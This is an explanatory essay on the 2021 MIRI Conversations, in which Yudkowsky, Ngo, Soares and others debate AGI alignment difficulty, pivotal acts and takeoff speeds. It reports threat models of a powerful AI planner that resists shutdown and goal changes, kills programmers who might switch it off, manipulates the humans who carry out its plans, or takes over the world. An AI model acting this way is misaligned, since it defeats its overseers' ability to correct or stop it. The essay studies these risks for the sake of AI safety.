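# The 2021 MIRI Conversations: How Alignment Researchers Disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky

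## Yudkowsky's standing in the field and how the 2021 conversations were held

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of written debates about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence will be and whether anyone can make it safe. In autumn 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who had been writing about that danger since the early 2000s, argued with other researchers who doubted much of his reasoning. He had started their field, AI alignment, which tries to make increasingly capable AI systems behave as people intend. The debates were mainly about aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Yudkowsky thought humanity was unlikely to survive the arrival of AGI. Some of his opponents thought alignment was easier than he did, and others expected AI's effects to grow gradually enough for people to prepare.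 The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, hosted the debates and published the message logs with very little editing.

### Yudkowsky and MIRI

Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, is self-taught and attended neither high school nor college. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its early work concerned "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed with a desire not to harm humans. In 2004 he proposed that such an AI should pursue what people would want if they had ideal knowledge and moral judgement. He also developed the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and quickly goes from below human ability to far above it. That work influenced the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*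 (2014), and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss Yudkowsky's proposals in their standard textbook on AI.

He also had a large readership. Between 2006 and 2009 he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers of the blog Overcoming Bias. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls being one of thousands of readers who watched them debate the future of AI there in 2008. In 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Its members still draw on "the Sequences", his collected essays on probability and errors in thinking. By 2021 LessWrong was one of the main places where alignment researchers published and criticised each other's work.

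Yudkowsky's authority came from having made the arguments early, from the people who learned to think about the subject by reading him, and from the institute, rather than from a degree or a university post. He remarked on how much of the early argument had gone his way. In a note to the first log, he wrote that people used to get stuck at the orthogonality thesis (the claim that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal), at instrumental convergence (the claim that most goals give an AI reason to seek power and resources), or at the possibility of superintelligence. His opponents in 2021 mostly got stuck elsewhere, having accepted much of his case before the debate started. They had to decide how far his early recognition of the problem counted in favour of his estimate of its difficulty.

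### The participants

Richard Ngo was the first to debate Yudkowsky. Ngo had written a report that built the case for worrying about AGI from first principles. Daniel Filan (2022) interviewed him about the report and the conversations with Yudkowsky in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Ngo worked at OpenAI by the time the logs came out, according to the introduction to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good).

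The same introduction lists Paul Christiano as working at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded that year after working on alignment at OpenAI. In 2014 he and Yudkowsky had co-written a paper with four others on how computer programs could cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation close to effective altruism, where she had written a long report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended her report in an essay.

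Rohin Shah was a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field. Carl Shulman came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which had sponsored Overcoming Bias while Yudkowsky wrote for it. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Beth Barnes also took part.

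Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, moderated the early debates and argued in several of them. With others, he and Yudkowsky had written "Corrigibility" (2015), a paper on how to build an AI that does not resist correction. By their account, it introduced the term "AI alignment problem". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, joined some of the discussions and prepared the logs for publication.

### Deference and the vocabulary of the logs

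Disagreement with a founder raises the question of how much his opinion should count apart from his arguments, which mostly doesn't come up between equals. *Deference* means giving a person's conclusion extra weight, beyond that of their reasons, because of who they are. The EA Forum's reference entry *Independent impression* defines an independent impression as a belief formed without such deference. An all-things-considered belief is one that allows for it. A plainer name for an independent impression is a person's *own view*.

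Suppose a researcher's own reasoning leads her to estimate a 20% chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. She learns that Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is nearly certain and, without hearing any new argument, raises her estimate to 35%. Her own view is still 20%, her *all-things-considered view* is 35%, and the fifteen-point difference is due to deference. If she instead raises her estimate because he shows her that a step in her plan would fail, her own view has changed and she has not deferred to him.

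People who don't separate their independent impressions from beliefs they have adjusted for others' views can easily count one man's opinion several times. If five researchers each move from 20% to 35% because of Yudkowsky's view and report only the higher figure, a listener will think all five reached it independently, when each figure partly reflects his opinion. The worry is an old one in this community. The EA Forum entry traces the idea to a comment Rolf Nelson left on Overcoming Bias in April 2008, and lists a post on independent impressions by Michael Aird dated 26 September 2021, when the MIRI debates were under way.

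An *update* is a change in how probable someone thinks a claim is, or in what they plan to do, after new evidence or argument. The word comes from Bayesian probability, which the Sequences taught to many readers. If evidence is twice as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, it should double the odds on the claim, raising a probability of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to about 33% (odds of 1 to 2). In the first session, Ngo said that the past decade's evidence on some of the most important variables pushed him towards updating in favour of alignment being easier.

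A *crux* is a point in a disagreement where changing one's mind would change one's conclusion. One came up within 15 minutes. Ngo suggested using an early AGI to do alignment research faster than people can. Yudkowsky answered that this would require an extreme degree of alignment in extremely dangerous territory, and Ngo said that this looked like a crux for him.

Argument and deference are not always easy to separate. About an hour into the same session, Ngo and Yudkowsky reached the question of what being good at science has in common with being good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky said that he had never had much luck explaining this, to Ngo or to others. He added that people who did not know the specifics could still realise that their estimates must be biased. This was an argument of a kind, since people who do not know how two things are connected tend to see them as more separable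 than they are. But a listener can correct for that bias only by assuming that the connection exists, and at this point Ngo had mostly Yudkowsky's word for it.

### How the conversations worked

MIRI set up several channels for the conversations on Discord, a chat service, where participants typed to each other live in scheduled sessions. At the first session, on 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky introduced himself as someone who thought alignment was extremely difficult, said he hoped to resolve the matter fully that day, and asked for a break after ninety minutes. Soares moderated, and he and Ngo also kept running summaries in shared Google documents, where others could comment in the margin. The published logs include these summaries and comments, coloured to distinguish them from the chat. The log with Shah also includes emails.

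The note at the head of the first log describes the transcripts as a complete record of the channels. MIRI's editors corrected typos and a few confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks, figures and links, and withheld the names of people who preferred not to be cited. According to the note, they cut nothing else of substance. They reordered some messages so that answers would follow questions, and marked these places with extra timestamps. The two men were often typing at once. For example, one long answer by Yudkowsky is marked 11:27 and 11:33, while Ngo's next question, placed below it, is marked 11:32. *2021 MIRI Conversations* credits Bensinger with editing and posting the series, and Matthew Graves with helping to format it.

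MIRI gives dates for the pieces, which are ordered as much by speaker as by date. Two of them are essays.

| Piece | Date in 2021 | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty | 5–12 September | Whether an AI strong enough to prevent disaster can be safe |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains | 14 September | Whether Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence yields useful predictions |
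| Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds" | 14–15 September | Whether AI's effects will grow smoothly or jump |
| Soares, Tallinn, and Yudkowsky discuss AGI cognition | 18–20 September | How an AI might turn on its makers; Soares's attempt to sharpen Ngo's critique |
| Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 20–21 September | Rival predictions and styles of forecasting |
| Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines (essay by Yudkowsky) | 19 October | Attack on forecasts like Cotra's |
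| Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors (essay by Karnofsky) | 23 December | Defence of Cotra's report |
| Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 21–22 September | Trend lines and AI's economic impact |
| More Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 22–24 September | Whether early prototypes have small effects |
| Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism | 23 September – 2 October | General rules for forecasting technology |
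| Ngo's view on alignment difficulty | 25 September | Ngo's own case, with comments |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts | 4 October | What kind of thinking an AI needs in order to stop anyone from building a world-destroying AGI |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI predictions and human intelligence | 19 October – 27 November | Near-term predictions; how human intelligence evolved |
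| Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures | 6–14 November | Why an AI's abilities might outrun its alignment |

Publication began ten weeks after the first session. GreaterWrong (2021), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists the first log on 15 November, the second on 18 November, the "Takeoff Speeds" debate on 22 November and its sequel on 25 November. The site's estimated reading times for these four logs total 264 minutes. The remaining pieces followed between late November 2021 and the end of February 2022. MIRI's blog carried *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) on 2 March, the day several participants answered readers' questions on LessWrong. In that closing discussion of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, one reader was glad to see talks that normally happen in private take place in public, and quoted LessWrong's count of 198,846 words for the whole series.

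### Yudkowsky's prefatory notes

The text was so long that most people were going to read summaries of the arguments. Yudkowsky expected this, and on 6 November, nine days before publication, he wrote two notes for the start of the first log.

Yudkowsky came to the conversation with guesses about where Ngo would disagree and things he wanted to say about those disagreements, while Ngo came with questions. On rereading, Yudkowsky noticed that he seemed to evade the questions or miss their point, though he thought he had answered many of them later. He wrote that it would have looked better if both had begun by stating their positions, or if he had only answered Ngo's questions.

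Yudkowsky also asked readers not to describe anything he said as his "main idea", "key point" or "primary argument". He suggested writing "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is", and describing a supposed main scenario as a hypothetical he had sketched in a conversation in September 2021. His reason was that people have different sticking points, so what he says changes drastically with the person he is talking to. Readers who pick out his main idea are guessing at his state of mind, often wrongly, but they can observe what he replied to Ngo. He said that some stumbling attempts to summarise the dialogue had prompted the request, but didn't say whose they were.

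This rule is hard to fault as a guide to accurate reporting, but it makes disagreeing with Yudkowsky awkward. A critic who hopes to overturn a conclusion looks for the argument it depends on. If the arguments in the log are answers fitted to Ngo's particular doubts, refuting one shows only that this answer fails, and Yudkowsky may have others. That could well be a fair description of how he reasons, but it leaves open what would count as refuting him. Summarisers had to compromise, as Shah (2022) did in his newsletter by setting out Yudkowsky's side as a numbered argument but calling it his argument "in this dialogue".

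### What the format favoured and what it restrained

The arrangements gave MIRI a good deal of control. It created the channels, its director moderated, and its staff edited the transcripts and wrote the short descriptions that many readers would use to choose what to read. It recommended two recent discussions as context, a question-and-answer session with Yudkowsky on "AGI interventions" and a set of comments by Soares. Yudkowsky also wrote both prefatory notes to the published record, and he used much of them to admit that he came across badly.

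However, MIRI gave up a host's most important power, which is deciding what people see. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) called the conversations "relatively unedited and raw", and the record does include Yudkowsky's failed explanations along with his good ones. MIRI copied the series to LessWrong, the EA Forum and the AI Alignment Forum, where anyone could object in the comments, and it included Karnofsky's rebuttal among the logs. Outside objections also reached the participants on 25 November, when Bensinger pasted extracts from the public comments on the second log into the channel where Shah and Yudkowsky had been talking.

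Yudkowsky's main critics in the conversations all came from organisations that already worked on alignment, forecasting or AI strategy, or funded such work. Nobody in the logs argued that the danger from AI was imaginary. This makes the disagreements more informative in one way, because the critics knew Yudkowsky's arguments well and had no motive to dismiss the subject. But their agreement on the basic danger is weak evidence for it, because people who did not accept the danger were unlikely to be in those channels.

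Yudkowsky answered live questions about his theory for hours, and such questioning exposes a theory's gaps. But it does not let the questioner lay out an alternative, and the discussion tends to proceed in the answerer's terms. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written on 25 September, Ngo explained that he had spent much of the debate "poking Eliezer about his views" and now wanted to put forward more positive beliefs of his own. By then, his first two debates with Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky's first with Christiano were over.

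## Richard Ngo on whether an AI strong enough to help could be safe

At the start of the first session, Ngo agreed that people would find it very difficult to align arbitrarily capable AIs. But he wasn't confident that they would have to do this themselves, because at some point AIs would be doing most of the work. Ngo and Yudkowsky therefore spent most of 5 and 8 September on the narrower question of whether an AI could be strong enough to get humanity out of danger without being dangerous itself.

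### Why Yudkowsky thought the world needed a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's argument starts just after someone has built AGI. In the best case he could imagine, only a few groups have the technology for three months to two years, and they choose not to scale it up far enough to destroy the world. After that, too many others have it, and someone will scale it up that far. So one of the first groups has to use its own AGI to stop the rest, which is what he meant by a *pivotal act*.

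Yudkowsky then argued that such an act must require superintelligence, because otherwise people could do it today, and he knew of no such act that they could. An AI that can contribute this much has to find plans that work in a complicated world, but training it to find them does not determine what goals the plans serve. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes but gave them no urge to maximise that. He expected training to miss its target in the same way, and thought that an AI with the wrong goal and the power to remake the world would, by default, kill everyone.

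Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act was to build self-replicating machines on the scale of molecules, release them into the open air, and have them melt all GPUs (the chips used to train AI). He wasn't proposing to do this. He had another act in mind that he thought would be easier to align an AI to perform, but it was also far outside what was politically acceptable, so he used the GPU example to convey how powerful and shocking a real pivotal act would be. This let him answer objections to the example by saying he had no such plan, but the other participants couldn't check whether the act he had in mind was any easier or would work.

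Ngo offered alternatives, such as having AIs do alignment research. AIs could also monitor AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to work together without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or they could help produce evidence frightening enough to make leaders hold AI back. Yudkowsky replied that countries would not accept monitoring strict enough to matter, and asked why people weren't already doing it if it could work. He thought persuading leaders would take superhuman manipulation, which was about the worst skill to try to align.

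The question about monitoring points to a weak step in the argument, because an act that is impossible now may become possible once AI has made people richer and more worried. Ngo expected that AIs of roughly human ability would first create great wealth and useful science, and that people would start to take AGI much more seriously. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between roughly human AI and AI that could destroy the world if someone scaled it up. Today's politics is a reasonable guide to what governments will accept if he was right, but not if the period is much longer.

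### Why a plan that works is dangerous

Yudkowsky called the dangerous ability *consequentialism*. A consequentialist system searches through possible courses of events and picks actions that lead to outcomes it ranks highly. This use of the term is unrelated to the moral theory. A person, for example, can find food in very different environments, so something in her must be picking out the movements that end in food, whatever else it does.

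Ngo asked where this happens in a cat hunting a mouse. He suggested somewhere between the part of the brain that recognises the mouse and the part that moves the limbs. Yudkowsky thought it was more spread out. When the cat misses, he said, small changes happen all over its brain, following rules that evolution shaped, and next time the changed parts work together towards catching the mouse. An observer could inspect the parts one at a time and find no search in any of them.

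He also asked people to imagine a time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no thoughts or desires, but it is lethal, because killing the programmers who might switch it off would lead to more paperclips. He thought the danger comes from the strength of the search for such outputs, however that search works inside.

On 12 September Soares restated the point because he wasn't sure he had gotten it across to Ngo. He imagined being handed a plan for a startup that would bring wealth and acclaim in almost any circumstances. To be that reliable, he argued, the plan must include ways of dealing with competitors and getting back on course when something goes wrong, no matter where it came from. The actions in a working plan all push in the same direction, like the light in a laser, while a clumsy plan undoes its own work, for instance by trading five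 oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges.

Soares then used the laser to explain why control is hard. To hit a distant target, the plan has to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it when it meets a mirror. But shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goal is like putting up a mirror. Alignment researchers want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except these human interventions. Yudkowsky praised the analogy for conveying why he thought corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction, goes against the nature of a powerful planner.

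Yudkowsky had his own comparison for people who hoped to get an AI's useful abilities without the dangerous ones. A system trained to drive red cars very well would also have the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common. A developer could try to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the skill. In the same way, he thought, an AI that could design molecular machines would be close to one that could take over the world.

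Yudkowsky's comparison makes his meaning clear but doesn't support his conclusion. Everyone knows that a car's color makes no difference to driving it, but Ngo doubted that science and conquest are as similar as driving cars of different colors.

When Ngo summarised Yudkowsky as saying that something would happen or couldn't be done, Yudkowsky asked for qualifiers such as "by default" or "I don't currently see how to". He said that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. His claim was about what the first builders would get with the methods and time they had. To rebut it, Ngo had to show that people were likely to find a safe design in time, not just that one was possible.

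### Ngo's case for understanding without ambition

Ngo thought that people could build AIs that understood the world much better than humans do but were less *agentic*, roughly meaning less driven by large goals over long periods. In humans, understanding and agency go together, which he attributed to our history. Our ancestors had to survive all day rather than solve mathematics problems. A genome is too small to carry what a person's parents knew, so each human has to learn about the world from scratch, which makes us more general. People want power largely because they evolved to take over tribes, but evolution did very little to fit their brains for science. Ngo therefore expected an AI as good as Einstein at science to be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

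Yudkowsky accepted most of the history but drew a different lesson from it. He argued that humans evolved their abilities by chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, and that these abilities turned out to be enough to build nuclear power stations, which had played no part in their evolution. He allowed that an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at the level of Einstein.

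Theorem-proving was their clearest test case. Ngo imagined training an AI on problems set by another AI until it could prove theorems far beyond human ability, without having any goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky said that if aliens offered an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, he would try to build a shallow system that had memorised an enormous number of proof patterns and searched through them. He conceded that his theory did not rule out this working. If an AI that only proved theorems could perform a pivotal act, he said, building one would immediately become the obvious line of research.

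But Yudkowsky couldn't see how a theorem would save anyone, and he thought alignment research was very unlike proving one, because people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a proof. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and usually has to plan experiments, which means searching for actions with particular effects. Ngo replied that an AI could have a little or a lot of ability to reason about its effects on the world, depending on its training. It might, for example, run experiments well for a few days and then lose track of what it was doing, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words), had turned out to work on about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by this tenfold jump, and Yudkowsky wouldn't have been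 surprised by a hundredfold one.

They also disagreed about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text-predicting model. Ngo counted it as some evidence for his side, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He would have been significantly less hopeful if language models had needed training in complex simulated worlds before they could reason. Yudkowsky attributed GPT-3's lack of agency to its shallowness. He thought it worked through a huge number of interacting memorised patterns, and that real generality required deeper ways of solving problems, which would also make an AI dangerous.

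If Yudkowsky was right about why GPT-3 was harmless, its harmlessness is little evidence about stronger systems. But even he found it hard to draw the line between shallow and deep. He began to suggest that GPT-4 might learn to multiply 27 by 18 and still be unable to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. Then he admitted that, judging by Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, those two abilities were awfully close. This fits his belief that abilities come in bundles, but it also suggests that systems he called shallow were learning something more general than he acknowledged.

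On 8 September Ngo proposed another kind of system, one that takes a goal and a description of a situation, possibly imaginary, and writes out a plan without acting on it. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea made sense and that such a system would be noticeably less dangerous. But he argued that if someone gave it the real world as its "imaginary" situation, it would become the dangerous planner without any internal change. When Soares pointed out that describing a plan differs from carrying it out, Yudkowsky answered that the difference was "one line of outer shell command".

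Ngo's fallback was to train such a system so that 99% of its thinking went into the problem and only 1% into manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought the 1% would be lethal in a system clever enough to design molecular machines. Shah, reviewing the debate for his newsletter, made a better case for such safeguards than Ngo had. He argued that if people have to carry out the plan themselves, the plan can kill them only if it is too complicated for them to see where it leads. The safeguard eventually fails, but it raises the level of intelligence at which failure means extinction, and Shah saw a real chance that this would be enough to reach a pivotal act.

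Ngo asked Yudkowsky how designing molecular machines differed from predicting the shapes of proteins, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had recently done without being generally intelligent. Yudkowsky said this could be a crux, a point that might change his mind. If both tasks needed the same kind of thinking, people could perhaps design molecular machines with an AlphaFold 3 that was as safe as AlphaFold 2. He didn't believe they did, though he called something close to that idea one of the more plausible miracles.

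### Ngo's write-up of 25 September

Ngo began his own document by observing that chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding had all been solved by AI systems far less general than people had expected. Chess, for example, was once thought the height of human reasoning, but the algorithm that solved it was useless for almost anything else. He thought this pattern would continue until AIs were superhuman at theorem-proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of research. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, before the world ended, but he did not think the same of building molecular machines.

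Ngo's explanation was that memorising patterns gradually turns into intelligence as a system stores more of them, because it has to find what they have in common and infer some parts from others. He admitted that this view came partly from hindsight, and that his view had been closer to Yudkowsky's before the GPT models appeared.

Humans seem to have leapt past chimpanzees, which is the obvious objection to Ngo's view. He doubted that the leap came from a new way of thinking, since the two species have such similar brains and evolved apart over a short time. He attributed it to humans' bigger brains, a set of small adaptations for learning from others, and a rich culture to learn from. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so he didn't expect them to gain suddenly from acquiring it. He expected acting in the world to be about as hard for an AI trained only to answer questions as science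 is for a chimpanzee. Beth Barnes wasn't persuaded, because she found it plausible that predicting the world and influencing it have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science.

Ngo saw most of the risk in AIs trained to achieve long-term goals in rich environments, and thought these were a long way off. He argued that AIs trained on limited tasks would have changed the situation by then. He also guessed that stopping other countries from leading in AI would take the US and China about as much effort as banning chemical weapons. Yudkowsky called this wholly false and said the effort would be closer to that of the First World War, with military threats against former allies. Carl Shulman agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than a chemical weapons ban, but pointed out that all the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, and Yudkowsky shifted somewhat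 in response.

Ngo wrote at the end of the document that he had found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected. But on balance he now thought AI riskier than before, mostly because he had decided that his measures would need more effort than governments seemed likely to make.

### The argument from "Deep Stuff"

Yudkowsky first brought up the bias he saw in other people's estimates forty minutes into the first session, when he told Ngo that Ngo did not know the "Deep Stuff" that proving theorems requires. He said that if Ngo saw how people reuse their thinking about handaxes and each other to do mathematics, Ngo would find it more plausible that an AI good at proofs would learn to manipulate humans.

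The general form of this argument is sound. If you can predict which way new information would change your view, you should change your view before you get it. A house buyer who expects the surveyor's report to be bad should lower her offer before reading it, but only if she has a good reason to expect that, such as damp on the walls.

Ngo accepted the point about his bias but added that there was also an opposite one. People who don't know how different human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be much more inclined to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. This seriously weakens his original argument that Ngo should correct his estimate without knowing the details. Ignorance can make abilities look too separate or too closely joined, and Ngo would need those details to tell which mistake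 he was making.

Yudkowsky had some evidence that both sides could inspect. In 2008 Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many domains, but GPT-3 then generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued, with a simpler design. Ngo could check this example and had already granted it, so to that extent the argument was fair. But Ngo's account of the history of chess and Go is evidence of the opposite mistake. Anyone who takes both examples seriously has some reason to distrust their own intuitions, but it isn't obvious which way to correct them.

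Suppose instead that a listener has no such evidence and thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI could do useful alignment research safely. She would drop to 20% if she understood the Deep Stuff and found it to be as Yudkowsky describes. If she thinks he is as likely to have seen something real as to be mistaken, she should lower her estimate to 40%. That may be reasonable, but she would be changing her estimate only out of deference to him. She can't answer the argument, because he has given her nothing to examine except his own reliability.

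Yudkowsky gave two kinds of reason for not supplying the details. One was that he didn't know how to teach them. He compared his critics to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to each refutation by designing something more complicated. He thought people needed homework exercises to learn to see consequentialism everywhere, and more of them if they lacked his particular mathematical talent, but he had not worked out which exercises to set. His own idea of optimisation had become clear only when he added a third example, a time-travel story he was writing, to human intelligence and evolution. This is plausible, since many ideas do take practice, but until someone produces the exercises, a person who can't see the pattern can't tell whether she needs more practice or the pattern isn't there.

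The other reason was secrecy. Ngo's document had suggested that Yudkowsky was extrapolating without a detailed account of how minds work. Yudkowsky replied that he was never confident without such an account, but that the world would not benefit from his winning debates by listing what GPT-like systems lacked. He gave a similar answer when Jaan Tallinn predicted that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, would deny any sharp difference between real reasoning and shallow pattern-matching. Yudkowsky said he did not trust Anthropic or DeepMind enough to argue the specifics with them. Someone who knew how to build AGI might well keep quiet, so his silence doesn't show whether he knew or was bluffing.

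Near the end of the 8 September discussion, Ngo suggested that Yudkowsky's claims about self-improving AI had relied too much on one very abstract idea, and that his claims about consequentialism now did the same. Yudkowsky replied that this might be what it feels like "to not get an abstraction". He may have been right, but someone who correctly rejects a bad abstraction feels much the same, so nothing Ngo could have reported about his own thinking would have shown which he was doing. Minutes earlier, Yudkowsky had conceded that AI had advanced a great deal without improving itself, and that he might have missed something there.

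### Soares's restatement and Alexander's review

Soares, who was on Yudkowsky's side, gave the best statement of Ngo's criticism. On 18 September, after a third debate, he wrote notes on what he thought Ngo had been trying to say. In Soares's account, Ngo found Yudkowsky's confidence about very advanced AI understandable, and Yudkowsky readily admitted that the near future might be strange, but he still needed to support his confidence about the period in between. Soares picked out two claims for which he thought Ngo had not yet heard explicit reasons. The first was that AIs able to end the danger differ in kind from the ones before them, which hardly matter. The second was that developers will cross this gap in a world much like today's, rather than one where people are ten times richer and major governments run AGI projects. Soares wrote that whenever Ngo pressed on these claims, the discussion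 had drifted away from them.

Soares's objection is stronger than Ngo's complaint about abstractions because it identifies exactly what is missing. It is also harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding, since Soares ran MIRI, shared most of Yudkowsky's views and had just explained consequentialism to Yudkowsky's satisfaction. He guessed that Yudkowsky's confidence really came from concrete scenarios. Every plan for saving the world that Yudkowsky could picture in detail needed a frightening AI, and the hopeful scenarios he heard from others seemed naive. Soares then gave the reply he expected from Ngo, that imagining today's world with AGI added teaches us little if the world will change before AGI arrives.

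Tallinn, who called these notes excellent, had already worked with Yudkowsky on a picture of the transition in which AI goes down a slide, reaches an edge and falls into superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought the slide could last months or even a couple of years, but did not expect the fall to take years. He was sure only that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would go over the edge, and was less sure about AIs at lower levels. The period before superintelligence came up again much later in the LessWrong discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, about Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. One commenter argued that the world will probably look quite different by the time superintelligence arrives, and that without some radical discontinuity, MIRI's case is plausible at most and far from certain.

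Yudkowsky won over at least one reader. Alexander (2022), in *Practically-a-book review*, treated Ngo's side as close to Eric Drexler's argument for "tool AI", systems that do one task superbly and have no plans of their own. For example, a chess engine can be unbeatable and still be unable to drive a car. Alexander had found this argument convincing when he first read Drexler. He recalled that Douglas Hofstadter had speculated in 1979 that a program able to beat the best chess players might prefer to study philosophy, and tools had since gone much further than Hofstadter expected. But Alexander wrote that Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo had "unconvinced" him.

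Alexander explained why with his own example, GPT-∞, which is exactly like GPT-3 except that it predicts text perfectly. If asked to complete a paper that solves alignment, it would write the solution, which looks like a safe pivotal act by a mere tool. But if asked to continue a story about what a malevolent superintelligence does in our situation, it would need a perfect model of that malevolent agent to write the story accurately. If something connected that model to GPT-∞'s outputs, GPT-∞ would become the agent. Alexander admitted that GPT-∞ isn't trying to make this connection, but he took Yudkowsky to fear that blind training for reward might make it by accident.

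GPT-∞ is infinitely capable, and Ngo had already agreed that we can say little about how an AI works at that extreme. His hopes were for systems only somewhat beyond human ability, which the example doesn't cover. But Alexander changed his mind for a reason he could restate and his readers could check, without taking anyone's word for the Deep Stuff. Shah also accepted the argument about consequentialism but remained more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He wished Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent more time on the question Ngo raised in the first fifteen minutes, whether an AI has to be frightening before it can do better alignment research than people.

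## Richard Ngo on whether Yudkowsky's theory had earned his confidence

Ngo and Yudkowsky held their third debate on 14 September 2021, two days after Soares had tried out his laser analogy. Yudkowsky proposed starting with Ngo's sense that Yudkowsky was making the same kind of mistake about consequentialism as he had once made about self-improving AI. This led them to discuss an argument Yudkowsky had had with someone else thirteen years earlier.

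### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

*Recursive self-improvement* is the process that would drive the intelligence explosion I. J. Good imagined. Suppose an AI takes twelve months to redesign itself, and each redesign lets it do the next one in two-thirds of the time. The second round takes eight months, the third takes a little over five, and all the rounds together fit into three years, however many there are. But if each round also requires 50% more work than the one before, every round takes twelve months and there is no intelligence explosion.

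In 2008 Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias that an AI could quickly surpass human ability in something like the first way. Hanson expected something closer to ordinary economic growth, because he thought an AI would need separate knowledge for separate subjects. He expected many developers to gather that knowledge gradually and borrow from each other, so no single system would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

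Over the next decade, researchers trained large neural networks on large amounts of data, and the results fully matched neither Hanson's view nor Yudkowsky's. The same simple methods worked on one subject after another, which was evidence against Hanson's view. But the networks improved because people built bigger ones and gave them more computing power, not because the AIs redesigned themselves. Yudkowsky had been right that AI could advance quickly but wrong about what would cause it to. He told Ngo that deep learning had changed his views a lot, though he didn't remember Paul Christiano's arguments doing so.

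Yudkowsky said elsewhere that if people can scale AI to interesting levels, even somewhat above human level, without the AI improving itself, it becomes more plausible that AI will stay at those levels for a while before any intelligence explosion. This helps Ngo's case because his hopes lay in that period, though Yudkowsky added that it wasn't clear such a period would help anyone.

### The Law of Earlier Failure

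Ngo explained his complaint of 8 September by saying that Yudkowsky's early writing had neglected how messy even a powerful abstraction like self-improvement gets when applied to the real world. He agreed that a large amount of consequentialism would be very dangerous, but he thought other things might do more to shape the world before any AI had that much.

Yudkowsky thought he had made a different mistake. His *Law of Earlier Failure* is that people imagine failing at the interesting part of a problem, when they usually fail before that at some boring part. For example, a startup may have good ideas about how its app will cope with a million users, but fail because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. In the same way, Yudkowsky had concentrated on the most interesting way for Hanson to be wrong and missed a duller one, which was that someone could make real progress on a problem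 by using 10,000 of Google's AI chips. He maintained that his argument about self-improvement was still correct about its own subject, and that something else had happened first.

Ngo called this difference mainly semantic and restated his objection. He said that anyone who turns an abstraction into a forecast is assuming that nothing else will make the abstraction much less relevant. If that assumption is false, the forecast is wrong, even if the reasoning about the abstraction is sound. Yudkowsky answered "Sure" and said that people should learn to say such assumptions out loud.

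This concession also affects the argument from consequentialism to extinction, which depends on the same assumption. Ngo said that a surprising revolution in AI would make the assumption harder to believe, even if nobody could say in advance what the revolution would be. For example, someone told in 2008 that such a revolution was coming should have become less sure that self-improvement was the key to the danger. Yudkowsky agreed that another revolution before AGI was entirely possible, and said that if he was wrong about other things, he could well be wrong in similar ways.

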